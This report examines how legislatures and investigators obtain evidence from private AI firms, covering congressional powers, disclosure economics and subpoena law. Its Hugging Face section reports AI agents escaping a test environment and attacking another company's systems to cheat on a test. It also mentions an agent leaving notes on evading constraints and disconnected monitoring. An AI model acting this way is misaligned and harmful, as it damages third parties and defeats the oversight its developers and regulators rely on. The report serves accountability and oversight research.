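# How legislatures and independent investigators get evidence from private AI firms

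## What legislatures cannot see inside private AI firms

Legislatures investigate to write better laws, supervise the government and inform the public. Most of their inquiries concern government departments, but some concern private companies, including frontier AI firms such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. Lawmakers investigating such a firm start at a disadvantage because the firm built the systems, tested them and wrote the records, while outsiders mostly see what it decides to publish. Economists call this information asymmetry, meaning that one party knows facts that bear on a decision and the party deciding does not.

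A legislature can try to get evidence from a private AI firm by writing a letter, issuing a legal order, sending people to the site, relying on outside experts whom the firm has let in, or passing a law that requires disclosure. How well each method works depends on what information the firm holds, who is allowed to ask for it, and what outsiders can reasonably conclude if the firm stays silent.

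### The facts and who holds them

Much of what lawmakers would want to know concerns AI systems that the public cannot use. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) uses the term internal deployment for making a system available only within the organisation that developed it. The term covers systems already in use, not those still under development. An internal system may also be more dangerous than the public version. Firms often run "helpful-only" models internally, which comply with any request, because researchers find the public version's refusals a nuisance. An internal system may also be able to read the company's private code, change experimental code and start training other models, which an ordinary customer's chatbot cannot do. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has set March 2028 as the target for an automated AI researcher, which would work inside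 the firm. Kwon and Casper add that today's choices about internal systems determine which products the public gets later, and how soon.

A legislator would want to know which unreleased models exist, what employees use them for and what permissions they have. Test results can help show whether the firm knew of a danger before it went ahead. Incident logs, which record what went wrong, can show whether a published mishap was isolated or one of many. The money, staff and computing power a firm devotes to safety give some indication of whether it is keeping its public commitments. All of this information is in the firm's own databases and budgets. Individual employees know parts of it, and Kwon and Casper think these insiders may be the only reliable source of information about whether a firm has broken a rule.

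Users complain about AI products on the open market, researchers test them, journalists write about them and competitors take them apart, whether or not the developer agrees. Systems used only inside a firm produce none of this evidence, so they are harder to monitor.

Each body that might seek the hidden facts faces a different limit. A congressional committee can investigate many subjects but has few technical staff. An agency such as the Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair business practices, can demand documents, but only under a statute that covers the firm and the conduct. A court can order a party to produce evidence only after someone has brought a case. Outside evaluators, who test models for dangerous abilities, often understand the technology best but have the least legal power, since they usually work on terms the firm has accepted.

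### How Congress organises an inquiry

The United States Congress has two chambers, the House of Representatives with 435 members and the Senate with 100. The Constitution does not mention committees or political parties. It lets each chamber write its own rules (Rapallo, 2026, *Mapping Minority Investigative Powers in Congress*), and both chambers have organized their work around the two parties and around committees with defined subjects. The party with more seats in a chamber, the majority, chairs every committee there and almost always has more members on it than the minority. The senior minority member of a committee, called the ranking member, has some staff and money to conduct inquiries and publish findings.

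The power to investigate belongs to each chamber of Congress as a whole. A committee has only the powers its chamber has delegated to it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Oversight and Investigations*. Some delegations are very broad. House rules let the Committee on Oversight and Government Reform investigate any matter at any time, even one that belongs to another committee. In the Senate, the Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations has long investigated fraud, waste and inefficiency in government.

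The majority's practical advantage over the minority is that it can compel evidence. It has the votes for a committee to approve a subpoena, a legally binding order to testify or hand over documents, which a single member cannot do alone. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Oversight Manual* (2026), individual members can still write letters, hold unofficial hearings, release staff reports and ask other bodies to investigate. These methods can be effective because Congress gets most of its information voluntarily. Rapallo cites a House inquiry into drug prices that obtained 1.5 million pages of non-public documents over two years without subpoenas. But a company that receives a chair's letter knows that a subpoena may follow. A ranking minority member's letter carries that threat only if the company expects the majority to change.

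The manual also describes two kinds of oversight that political scientists Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz distinguished in 1984. In "police patrol" oversight, Congress looks for problems on its own initiative by examining a sample of activity. In "fire alarm" oversight, it relies on citizens, interest groups and the press to report problems, and then concentrates on those. The manual's example of a fire alarm is from 2014, when news reports and an inspector general revealed that veterans had died while waiting for hospital care, and Congress responded with investigations and legislation. McCubbins and Schwartz were writing about government agencies, but the distinction also applies to companies, and it explains much of why internal AI is hard for Congress to oversee. The veterans had families, doctors and local reporters who could raise the alarm, but few people outside a firm can do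 so about an AI system that only its employees use. Lawmakers therefore either examine such systems on their own initiative or wait for an insider to report a problem.

Democrats will take control of these powers when the new Congress convenes on 3 January 2027. Republicans went into the elections of 3 November 2026 with a 53–47 majority in the Senate and a narrow one in the House, according to Outlook India's *US Midterm Election Results 2026* (2026). Democrats won both chambers, taking seven Republican Senate seats according to NPR's *Democrats win full control of Congress* (2026). Until January they remain in the minority and can only make requests. *What a Democratic Congress Means for Oversight in 2027* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Morrison Foerster, warns companies that the incoming chairs can already send letters and requests to preserve documents. The firm expects subpoenas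 early in 2027, once the committees have adopted their rules.

President Trump can still veto legislation, and the Democrats will not have the two-thirds of both chambers needed to override him. Subpoenas need no presidential signature (Gioino, 2026, *‘Lawyer up’*), and they reach private companies as well as officials. Morrison Foerster predicts that, with comprehensive legislation unlikely, Congress will deal with AI mainly through hearings and requests for information. It names the House Energy and Commerce Committee and the Senate Commerce and Banking Committees among those to watch. The forecast calls for some caution because the law firm sells advice to companies that fear such requests. AI will also have to compete with other investigations for staff and hearing time. Robert Garcia, who is in line to chair House Oversight, greeted the result with the words "Lawyer up", but the targets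 he has named are chiefly the businesses of the president's family.

### Why an administration may not want a finding

The president and federal agencies have a stake in what Congress finds when it investigates a private firm. A finding may show that an agency knew of a danger and did nothing, contradict a policy the president has publicly defended, or embarrass a company that holds government contracts. Morrison Foerster expects the new majorities to examine corporate donations, contracts and federal support for favoured industries, so an inquiry into a company could quickly become an inquiry into the administration.

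Publicity gives an administration more to lose from congressional oversight. Rapallo cites the legal scholar Josh Chafetz, who describes oversight as partly a way for Congress to compete with the other branches for public support, and therefore for power. An accurate finding can thus hurt an administration even if it leads to no new law.

When the president's party controls Congress, the two branches have less reason to clash. Rapallo notes that Republican members were criticized in 2025 for failing to investigate apparent violations of law by the administration, and that many of them seemed uninterested in protecting Congress's prerogatives. From January 2027, the same administration will face committee chairs from the other party. They will be more eager to investigate, and the agencies will have more reason to be careful about what they hand over.

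### What an outsider can infer from silence

A subpoena is most useful when a committee knows what to ask for. Otherwise, lawmakers have to draw conclusions from what a firm has published and what it has left out. Economists have worked out fairly precisely when that is possible.

Sanford Grossman, in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981), and Paul Milgrom, in *Good News and Bad News* (1981), argued that a seller with good news will reveal it, so a sensible buyer treats silence as bad news. Milgrom's non-technical review *What the Seller Won't Tell You* (2008) gives the example of a furnace salesman who displays a chart of one model's projected lifetime cost. The buyer should wonder about the charts the salesman didn't show.

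The full argument predicts that almost nobody stays silent in the end. Smith, in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, a set of teaching slides from Stanford University, illustrates this with student grades. Suppose that grade averages are spread evenly between 2.0 and 4.0, and that each student can either show an employer a genuine transcript or say nothing. At first, only students with 3.8 or more show theirs. The silent students then average 2.9, and the employer, who cannot tell them apart, rates them all at 2.9. Every silent student above 2.9 now loses by keeping quiet, so they all show their transcripts. The remaining silent students average 2.45, which gives those above 2.45 a reason to come forward too. This process, which economists call unravelling, continues until only a student at the very bottom has nothing to gain from speaking.

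If AI firms behaved like these students, a legislature would have little need for powers to compel disclosure. A firm whose model had done well on a safety test, such as one for help with weapons, would publish the score. The public could assume the worst about any firm that didn't, so firms would publish all but the most damning results.

Unravelling requires that publishing cost nothing and that outsiders know the firm has the information. Outsiders must also be able to trust a published result, either because an auditor has checked it or because the firm would be taken to court over a false one.

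### Where the inference fails

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information even when releasing it would not affect the firm's future earnings, which rules out protecting business secrets as the reason. His explanation is that some managers have nothing to report and cannot credibly prove it, so a manager with bad news can keep quiet and pass for one of them.

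An example shows how much this helps firms hide poor safety practice. Suppose the quality of a firm's safety practice is equally likely to be any value between 0 and 1. Half of all firms have solid evidence of their quality, half have none, and outsiders cannot tell which firms have it. A firm with evidence may publish it truthfully or stay silent. Outsiders believe published results and rate a silent firm at the average quality of all silent firms.

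Let T be the quality at which a firm with evidence does equally well by publishing and by keeping quiet. Firms with evidence publish if they are above T and hide their result if they are below it. Out of every 100 firms, 50 have no evidence, and their average quality is 0.5. Another 50 × T are hiding a result, and their average quality is T/2. The average over everyone who is silent is therefore

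(50 × 0.5 + 50T × T/2) / (50 + 50T) = (1 + T²) / (2 + 2T).

A firm exactly at T gets the rating T if it publishes and this average if it stays silent, so the two must be equal. Multiplying out gives T² + 2T − 1 = 0, whose positive solution is T = √2 − 1, or about 0.41. The unravelling stops there, and every firm whose evidence puts it below 0.41 stays silent.

About 29 of the 100 firms publish, 21 conceal a poor result and 50 have no evidence to publish. A legislator who accused a silent firm of hiding something would be wrong about seven times in ten. Because outsiders can't tell the two kinds of silent firm apart, they rate both at 0.41. This underrates the firms with no evidence, whose true average is 0.5, and overrates the concealing firms, whose true average is about 0.21.

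More firms can withhold evidence when it is more believable that they have none. Smith's slides prove that the cut-off is always below the average quality and rises with the share of firms that lack evidence. In the example, if one firm in ten lacks evidence, the cut-off falls from 0.41 to 0.24. If nine in ten lack it, the cut-off is 0.49, and nearly half of the firms with evidence withhold it.

Proof that an AI firm ran a test is useful even without the result, because the firm can no longer claim not to know the result. Once a committee knows that a firm tested an unreleased model for a given ability, it can infer that silence about the outcome suggests an unfavorable result, much as in Grossman's and Milgrom's work on disclosure. So it makes sense for the committee to ask which tests the firm ran, and when, before arguing over the scores.

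The cost of disclosure can also keep a firm silent, even when everyone knows that it has the information. In a model that Smith attributes to Boyan Jovanovic and Robert Verrecchia, publishing has a fixed cost, such as the value of a secret that a competitor would learn. On the same scale from 0 to 1, a cost of 0.1 keeps every firm below 0.2 silent, and at a cost of 0.5 or more no firm publishes. Kwon and Casper accept that AI firms have legitimate secrets in their models and in how they build and test them, and that forced disclosure could leak these to competitors. A silent firm may therefore have bad news, no news, or moderately good news that is not worth the cost of publishing.

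In these models, the firm cares only about its immediate rating. Smith notes that real managers often announce bad news, and suggests that they may want a reputation for candour or fear a lawsuit if they delay. The models also treat ignorance as a matter of luck, whereas an AI firm decides which tests to run. A firm that fears a bad result can choose not to run the test, and can then truthfully say that it has no evidence. That possibility makes the problem worse than the figure of 0.41 implies, and disclosing existing records would not address it.

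### When the regulator needs the facts to get the facts

In Dye's setting, outsiders know that the firm exists and what they want to learn about it. With internal AI systems, they may not know even that. Kwon and Casper reviewed the European Union's AI Act and its code of practice, state laws in California and New York, and the proposed federal Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, all as they stood in January 2026. They looked for ways an internal system could escape each of them.

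The two state laws require large developers to assess a model before using it "extensively" inside the firm, but neither defines the term. Kwon and Casper describe another gap, in which a firm assesses a system in January and then adjusts it every day throughout February, retraining it a little and connecting it to new tools. By March the system may be able to do far more, yet the firm can regard each change as too small to report. The periodic reports that the state laws require are summaries and need not include the underlying test data or the raw incident logs, so an official who reads one cannot check it independently.

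The most serious problem in their account is that a regulator may need jurisdiction to obtain the facts that would establish it. Ordinarily, a regulator first establishes that an activity falls within its jurisdiction, then compels disclosure, assesses compliance and enforces the rules. For an internal system, jurisdiction may depend on how much computing power was used to train it, what it can do and whether anyone is using it. The regulator cannot compel the firm to reveal these facts until it has jurisdiction.

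The proposed federal act would let the Department of Energy obtain code, training data and the model itself from a covered developer on request, but officials cannot send a request to a developer they do not know is covered. The act's ban on deploying a model without complying would give developers some reason to comply, but it defines deployment as release outside the developer's custody, so it would not cover internal use. Kwon and Casper conclude that a company could run a highly capable internal system for years in breach of the act, and that nobody would find out unless an employee spoke up or the company eventually released the system.

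This circular problem is less severe for the best-known firms. OpenAI and Anthropic are widely known to train very large models, so a regulator would have little trouble deciding to contact them. Officials would still lack a list of the systems running inside these firms and some idea of what those systems can do. New York's law requires large developers to register. Kwon and Casper credit this requirement with helping to identify who is covered, but the register does not show which systems each developer operates.

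Kwon and Casper think this ignorance is avoidable. American nuclear plants have on-site government inspectors with access to live monitoring data, and drug companies submit their trial plans to the Food and Drug Administration before testing begins. In both industries, regulators get information early, while the risks are still poorly understood. Kwon and Casper found no comparable arrangement for internal AI in the laws they examined.

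A congressional committee's demands must serve a valid legislative purpose and be pertinent to an inquiry that its chamber has authorised. Rapallo stresses that this test is broad and does not require a specific bill. A committee studying whether the law should cover internal AI systems can therefore ask a firm what it is running without first proving, as a regulator would have to, that existing law already covers those systems. It is harder for the committee to establish whether the answer is complete, because the records that would expose an omission belong to the firm.

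## How Congress asks: letters, interviews and subpoenas

Congressional investigators usually begin with voluntary requests and turn to legal orders if those fail. A typical inquiry starts with a request to preserve records, followed by letters, briefings and interviews, and then subpoenas and public hearings, although committees often skip steps. A firm's obligations at each stage, and the risks of answering falsely, depend on federal criminal law and the House and Senate's own rules.

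### What each request requires

A company can legally ignore a letter from Congress, but it may break the law if it lies in reply. Section 1001 of the federal criminal code makes it a crime, punishable by up to five years in prison, to knowingly make a materially false statement to the federal government. For congressional inquiries, it covers statements made in an investigation under the authority of a committee, subcommittee or similar body, whether or not the speaker is under oath. A witness who lies under oath commits perjury, and a separate law punishes anyone who corruptly obstructs a congressional inquiry, for example by destroying records.

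A false answer to a committee chair is therefore much riskier than the same answer to a group of members writing on their own behalf, because section 1001 probably does not cover replies to their letter.

| Request | Who can start it | What the firm must do | What a false answer risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preservation request | Any member | Nothing, on the strength of the letter alone | Obstruction charges, if someone destroys records to hinder a committee's inquiry |
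| Request letter | Any member | Nothing | Prosecution under section 1001, if a committee is investigating |
| Briefing | Any member, though firms take committees more seriously | Nothing | As for a letter, but harder to prove without a transcript |
| Transcribed interview | A committee, usually through its chair | Nothing | Prosecution under section 1001, with a transcript as evidence |
| Deposition | A committee or chair with authority under chamber rules | Send the witness, if there is a subpoena | Perjury charges |
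| Subpoena | A committee by vote, or its chair where the rules allow | Hand over the documents or appear, subject to valid objections | Perjury charges for sworn testimony; false-statement or obstruction charges for documents |
| Public hearing | The chair | Appear, if there is a subpoena | Perjury charges if the witness is under oath; otherwise section 1001 may apply |

Preservation requests come first because a subpoena cannot recover a message that no longer exists. In December 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told two House committees that he had regularly deleted his messages, including some exchanged with President Trump, and promised to keep future ones, according to WXXI News' *Lawmakers describe 'willful blindness' by Nvidia's Huang about national security* (2026).

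A letter to Altman from the House Oversight Committee (2026) shows what a chair's request usually contains. James Comer, the committee's Republican chair, wrote that he was investigating conflicts of interest where nonprofits invest in companies, and that the results would inform possible legislation. He asked for a briefing from the officer who oversees OpenAI's audit committee, and for all documents since 2015 about that committee and the firm's conflict-of-interest policies. He gave OpenAI two weeks to respond and cited his committee's broad authority under House rules. Chairs state a legislative purpose in such letters partly because they may later have to defend a subpoena on the same subject.

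In a briefing, company officials explain a subject to members or their staff, usually in private and without a transcript. OpenAI and Anthropic briefed a House committee on their advanced cyber models in April 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models* (2026). OpenAI said it had given several briefings in Congress that week, and Anthropic said it briefed congressional staff regularly. Staff can learn a technical subject quickly this way, but the company chooses much of what they hear.

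A transcribed interview leaves a better record, because a court reporter takes down every answer. Legal 500's *Democrats Win Big* (2026), an article by the law firm Wiley, describes committees turning to these interviews to establish facts without waiting for documents or a hearing. The interviews have no formal rules of procedure, and no judge is present to settle disputes over questions. Witnesses attend voluntarily, but some have faced criminal charges over allegedly false answers. Some committees now film the interviews and post clips online, which gives executives another reason to prepare carefully.

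Depositions are sworn, and their rules change from one Congress to the next. According to Wiley, in 2019 a new Democratic House majority let committee lawyers take depositions with no member present, which made them easier to schedule. In 2023 a new Republican majority limited private witnesses to two lawyers each.

The possibility of a subpoena can be enough to get a witness to appear. On 4 November 2026 three Republican House chairs asked Huang to attend a closed briefing. Eight days later they said he was willing to come, and one of them said all three would subpoena him if he did not, according to CBS News' *GOP lawmakers negotiating for Jensen Huang to appear before Congress*. Anyone who receives a subpoena can object that it is too broad or that some documents are privileged, and the two sides often negotiate what counts as compliance. A firm that simply refuses risks contempt of Congress.

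Committees often hold public hearings late in an inquiry, because members can question witnesses more effectively once they have the documents. Hearings also let the public judge the witnesses, which letters and private briefings do not.

### Why the minority can only ask

The majority controls subpoenas more tightly in the House than in the Senate. In most House committees, the chair can issue a subpoena alone. Senate committees have more often required a committee vote or the agreement of the ranking member, which gives the minority some influence.

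Republicans on the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee changed its rules in the current Congress so that the chair can issue subpoenas without a vote or the minority's consent. Rand Paul, the Republican chair, has used the new power, according to Wiley, which says Democrats will probably keep it. If they do, a Democratic chair could subpoena an AI firm in 2027 even if every Republican on the committee objects.

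Under both chambers' rules, minority members have a right to call their own witnesses for at least one day of most committee hearings. But the witnesses come voluntarily, and the majority decides whether to hold a hearing. In August 2026, 19 House members led by two Democrats, Greg Casar and Delia Ramirez, wanted to question Altman and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, in public. MeriTalk reported that they had to write to the Republican Speaker, Mike Johnson, and ask him to arrange it. Johnson had met Altman in June and called the meeting productive, according to The Next Web's *House Democrats want AI CEOs under oath*.

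### What Congress may investigate

The Constitution does not mention a power to investigate, but the Supreme Court held in *McGrain v. Daugherty* (1927) that Congress has one and that it extends to private citizens. A Senate committee was examining why Attorney General Harry Daugherty had failed to prosecute certain offences, and it summoned his brother Mally, who ran a bank in Ohio. Mally Daugherty ignored two subpoenas, so the Senate had him arrested. The justices upheld the Senate's power to do this, reasoning that a legislature needs information to legislate wisely, that other people often hold that information, and that some will not give it up voluntarily. They also presumed that the Senate had a legislative purpose, although its resolution had not explicitly stated one.

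Congress used this power aggressively in the 1950s, when the House Un-American Activities Committee questioned people about ties to communism. John Watkins, a labour organiser, talked about his own past but refused to identify people who he believed had left the Communist Party. The Court overturned his contempt conviction in *Watkins v. United States* (1957). Chief Justice Earl Warren wrote that Congress has no power to expose private affairs for the sake of exposure. He also wrote that a witness who risks prosecution for refusing to answer must be able to tell what the inquiry is about and how the question relates to it, which lawyers call pertinence. The House had defined the committee's subject so vaguely, and the chair had explained it so poorly, that Watkins could not judge whether the questions were pertinent.

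Two years later the Court gave witnesses less protection. Lloyd Barenblatt, a former psychology instructor at Vassar College, refused to tell the same committee whether he had been a Communist, arguing that the First Amendment protected his beliefs and associations. In *Barenblatt v. United States* (1959), the justices upheld his conviction by five votes to four. They found that the government's interest in the answer outweighed his interest in silence, and that the committee had made its subject, Communist activity in education, clear enough. The majority also declined to examine the members' motives as long as Congress was acting within its constitutional powers. After *Barenblatt*, the ban on exposure for its own sake became hard to enforce, because a question that bears on a possible law can be lawful even if the committee member asking it wants embarrassing headlines.

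*Eastland v. United States Servicemen's Fund* (1975) made it difficult to challenge a congressional subpoena in advance. The Fund supported coffeehouses near military bases where soldiers could hear criticism of the Vietnam War. A Senate subcommittee subpoenaed the Fund's bank records, and the Fund sued to stop it. The Supreme Court ruled that the Constitution's Speech or Debate Clause, which shields members of Congress from lawsuits over their legislative acts, barred the suit. It added that an inquiry does not have to promise a useful result, because investigations, like research, sometimes lead nowhere. A company that objects to a committee's subpoena therefore usually has to negotiate, or refuse and defend itself afterwards.

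These rulings leave AI firms few grounds for objecting to questions about their systems, but questions about an executive's private life need a clearer connection to legislation. The chairs who wanted to ask Huang about a personal relationship said they were examining Nvidia's protection against foreign espionage.

### How a committee learns what to ask for

In August 2021, Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Marsha Blackburn, a Republican, asked Facebook for its research on how its products affected young people's mental health. Facebook sent six pages that did not include its own studies.

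Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager, copied thousands of pages of internal documents and gave them to Congress, *The Wall Street Journal* and the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates what public companies tell investors. In a 2019 presentation, Facebook's researchers wrote that Instagram made body-image issues worse for one in three teenage girls. When Haugen testified in October 2021, senators could ask about particular studies rather than whether any existed. Facebook replied that the figure referred only to girls who had already reported such issues, so outsiders still needed the company's help to interpret the documents.

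Haugen could present her evidence as a report of securities violations, which federal law protects, but an AI employee who thinks a model is dangerous may have no broken law to report. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, partly deals with this problem. It bars frontier AI developers from punishing employees who report a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk, but it covers only employees whose work involves assessing or managing serious safety incidents. They may report to the state attorney general, a federal authority or people inside the firm with the relevant responsibility. The act does not mention Congress by name. An older California law protects employees who testify in a public body's inquiry, but only if they reasonably believe they are disclosing a violation of law.

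The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would give AI employees federal protection when they tell Congress about a serious danger, even if the firm has broken no law. Lawmakers have meanwhile asked companies to protect employees voluntarily. *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that twenty House Democrats pressed OpenAI's Sam Altman on 31 October 2026 over the firing of safety researchers and asked him to protect the company's whistleblowers.

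### The Hugging Face letters

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, announced that an intruder had broken into its systems. Five days later OpenAI acknowledged that the intruder was its own AI. OpenAI had lowered the safeguards on AI agents, models that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves, for a cybersecurity test. The agents got out of the test environment and attacked Hugging Face to try to cheat on the test.

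The first request from a committee was a letter from the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), dated 31 July. In it, Andy Ogles, the Republican chair of the cybersecurity subcommittee, and Delia Ramirez, its ranking Democrat, asked OpenAI for a briefing. They set no deadline and listed no questions.

Ten days later 29 House members, led by Casar and his fellow Democrat Doris Matsui, asked for much more. Their letter (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, 2026) asked OpenAI to release its logs of the incident to the public and to answer 23 questions by 24 August. They wanted a timeline, the instructions and scoring incentives given to the models, and the models' written reasoning. They also asked how many times in the past year an internal model had acted outside its authorised limits, and how many of those events OpenAI had disclosed to anyone. Finally, they asked how and when OpenAI had classified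 these models under its Preparedness Framework, the company's own rules for dangerous capabilities.

In their letter, the members cited Reuters for reports that an agent had left notes on how others could get free of OpenAI's constraints, and that earlier tests had included cases of disconnected monitoring systems. They would not have asked about either if they had relied only on OpenAI's disclosures. The Next Web's article therefore exaggerates when it claims that every fact Congress was asking about had first appeared in a blog post from the company responsible.

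OpenAI replied on 31 August, a week late. Two days later Casar (2026) called the response insufficient and told Altman that OpenAI had failed to release the logs. The company had referred him to a conference presentation, a blog post, technical reports from Hugging Face and the software firm JFrog, and the work of two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research. Mother Jones, however, reported that OpenAI provided some of the logs on 31 August. Casar's letter is better evidence because he had seen the reply, but he was objecting that the logs were not made public and does not say whether OpenAI shared any privately.

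The published reports answered some of the August questions. From them Casar could establish that agents had first crossed OpenAI's internet boundary on 26 May, and that its security systems had flagged suspicious activity on 27 June and 5 July. But he listed nine unresolved matters. OpenAI had not said how often its models had gained unauthorised access to the internet. In a footnote to its reply, it acknowledged earlier activity in May and June but did not describe or count it. Lawmakers had therefore learned a good deal about one publicised event, but could not tell how unusual it was. The company also had not given the models' classification, named any government agency it had informed, or explained what became of the credentials and data the agents took.

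Anthropic's reply left a similar gap. The company had disclosed on 30 July that its models had reached the open internet in three incidents during tests, and 22 House members had sent it their own list of questions. According to the Office of Rep. Greg Casar's *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (2026), Anthropic did not fully answer most of them. It did not say how many times in the past year its internal models had acted outside their authorised containers. Casar gave OpenAI and Anthropic until 15 September to improve their replies. These assessments come from the lawmaker who wrote the questions, and the companies may have thought some of them too broad or too sensitive to answer in public.

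Two senators then wrote to Altman on 9 September. Blumenthal (2026), a member of the minority party, asked him to answer seven questions by 24 September. He requested a list of all related incidents because an OpenAI employee had told *Time* that such incidents had been happening inside the company for a while. He also asked whether OpenAI had restricted what METR and Redwood could see, and when the safety committee that advises OpenAI's board had learned of the breach.

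Josh Hawley, a Republican who chairs a Senate subcommittee on disaster management, sent the other letter, which opened a formal investigation. Solender and Curi (2026) reported in *Scoop* that Hawley demanded answers to 16 questions by 1 October, along with documents about the incident and OpenAI's internal policies. He argued that OpenAI had known its agents were misbehaving and let the tests continue. MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident* (2026) quotes his complaint that OpenAI had redacted important details about the main model involved. An OpenAI spokesman responded that the company had investigated extensively and published a detailed report, according to ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026). That response did not address Hawley's complaint about the redactions.

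Hawley held a hearing on 30 September, the day before his deadline. He said Altman had declined an invitation to testify (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). The senators heard instead from METR's president, the head of another AI research group, a former OpenAI researcher, a law professor and an executive from an industrial security company. They could explain the attack and argue for new laws, but none could speak for OpenAI about what its managers knew and when. The subcommittee's ranking Democrat, Andy Kim, worried that many similar incidents might never become public. The hearing ended without agreement on what to do next (Krishnan, 2026, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*).

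Some states had already issued binding demands. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, subpoenaed OpenAI about this incident and others at the end of September, and the company said it looked forward to providing information, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. Alabama had also issued a subpoena, and the lawyer Katherine Robertson complained that by 18 September OpenAI had not handed over everything the state wanted (Knowles 2026, *Katherine Robertson*).

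Public reporting up to early December does not show whether OpenAI answered Hawley's or Blumenthal's questions, or whether it gave Congress the full logs. The company could have replied confidentially. There is also no public sign that a congressional committee subpoenaed it over the breach. The rule that lets Rand Paul issue subpoenas alone applies to him as chair of the full committee and does not automatically give Hawley the same power in a subcommittee inquiry.

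### A chair who had already issued subpoenas

Jim Jordan, the Republican chair of the House Judiciary Committee, was in a stronger position than Casar when he wrote to 16 technology firms in March 2025, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Nvidia and Google's parent company, Alphabet. He asked them to hand over, within two weeks, their communications with the Biden administration, to see whether officials had pressed them to censor lawful speech in AI products. The letters had no legal force. But two weeks earlier he had subpoenaed eight technology companies in an inquiry into foreign governments' restrictions on speech, so the firms had good reason to think he might issue more subpoenas.

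His request was also easier to check. A company and a government department usually each keep a copy of the messages between them, so investigators have some chance of noticing if the company leaves one out. OpenAI held the logs Casar wanted, and several of his questions required the company to search those logs and count incidents itself.

Even under subpoena, a company may not hand over everything at once. Jordan had subpoenaed Meta, Facebook's parent company, in February 2023 for records of its contacts with the government over content moderation. By July he was dissatisfied with what he had received and scheduled a committee vote on holding Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, in contempt. Meta then handed over more internal documents, and Jordan put the vote on hold.

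## What a firm may refuse, and how a subpoena is enforced

A company can rarely challenge a congressional subpoena in advance, so it takes its objections to the committee, and the chair rules on them. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) says negotiation resolves the vast majority of congressional investigations, but both sides consider what a court would do if the talks failed.

A company is more likely to get an early court hearing when a committee seeks its records from a third party, such as its bank or accountant. The third party has little reason to risk contempt for the company's sake, so courts have been more willing to let the company sue to block the handover, according to the Congressional Research Service. An AI firm might try this if a committee subpoenaed its cloud provider. Such suits can take years. In 2019 a House committee subpoenaed President Trump's accounting firm, Mazars,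 for his financial records. Trump sued, and the appeals court was still ruling on the subpoena in 2022 (*Trump v. Mazars USA, LLP*, opinion by Srinivasan).

### Constitutional objections

The Fifth Amendment lets people refuse to give testimony that could help convict them of a crime, and Congress accepts such refusals. But the Supreme Court ruled in *Hale v. Henkel* (1906) that a corporation cannot claim this privilege, and in *Braswell v. United States* (1988) that an employee who keeps a company's records must produce them even if doing so incriminates him. An AI executive could therefore decline to say what he knew about a security breach, but his company would still have to hand over his work emails about it.

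Ralph de la Torre, who ran the hospital company Steward Health Care, tried to use his Fifth Amendment privilege to avoid attending a hearing. The Senate health committee subpoenaed him in July 2024 to explain Steward's bankruptcy. His lawyers sent letters but he didn't attend, and the Senate voted unanimously to hold him in criminal contempt. He then sued the committee and lost on 31 July 2026 in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington that handles most litigation over congressional subpoenas. Judge Patricia Millett's opinion in *de la Torre v. Cassidy* (2026) held that the committee could call him even if it expected no answers, and that the Speech or Debate Clause barred his suit. Arnold & Porter's *D.C. Circuit Reaffirms That Congressional Witnesses Must Appear to Invoke the Fifth* (2026) concludes that a witness has to attend and claim the privilege in response to specific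 questions.

A witness who attends a hearing but refuses to answer questions may still face a contempt vote. Anthony Fauci, the former government infectious-disease expert, attended a Senate hearing on 29 July 2026 and invoked the Fifth Amendment more than a hundred times. Eight days later the committee voted along party lines to hold him in contempt, according to Covington's *Fauci Contempt Vote Underscores Renewed Stakes of Congressional Testimony* (2026). President Biden had pardoned Fauci in January 2025, which raised the question of how his answers could still incriminate him.

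To get the testimony, a committee can ask a court to grant the witness immunity. The witness must then answer, but prosecutors cannot use the answers against the witness, which can undermine a criminal case. Oliver North testified to Congress under immunity in 1987 about secret arms sales to Iran, and in 1990 an appeals court set aside his convictions because his testimony might have influenced the witnesses at his trial.

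Crowell & Moring's *Protecting Sensitive Data During Congressional Inquiries* notes that Congress also recognises First Amendment objections, though these can fail in court, as Barenblatt's did. Judges have sometimes avoided the constitutional question by reading a committee's authority narrowly. In *United States v. Rumely* (1953), the secretary of a group that sold political books refused to tell a House committee who had bought them in bulk. The House had told the committee to investigate lobbying. The Supreme Court decided that "lobbying" meant only direct contact with Congress, so the committee had no right to the names.

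Technology firms can argue that their rules about what appears on their services are editorial choices, like a newspaper's. Backpage, a classified-advertising website, made this argument to a Senate subcommittee in 2015 and lost in the district court. An AI firm could say the same about the rules its chatbots follow, but the argument would be harder to apply to security logs or the results of a weapons test.

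The Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches, protects companies, and a subpoena can violate it by demanding far more than the inquiry needs. But the Supreme Court has tolerated very broad requests. In *McPhaul v. United States* (1960) it upheld a contempt conviction over a subpoena for all of an organisation's records about its structure, affiliations and finances, because the inquiry was broad. A firm that objects that a subpoena is too broad is usually opening a negotiation. It may propose a shorter period, the mailboxes of fewer employees or an agreed list of search terms. Committee staff have some reason to accept, because they will have to read whatever arrives. A subpoena requires the firm to search its own files and gives the staff no right to enter its offices.

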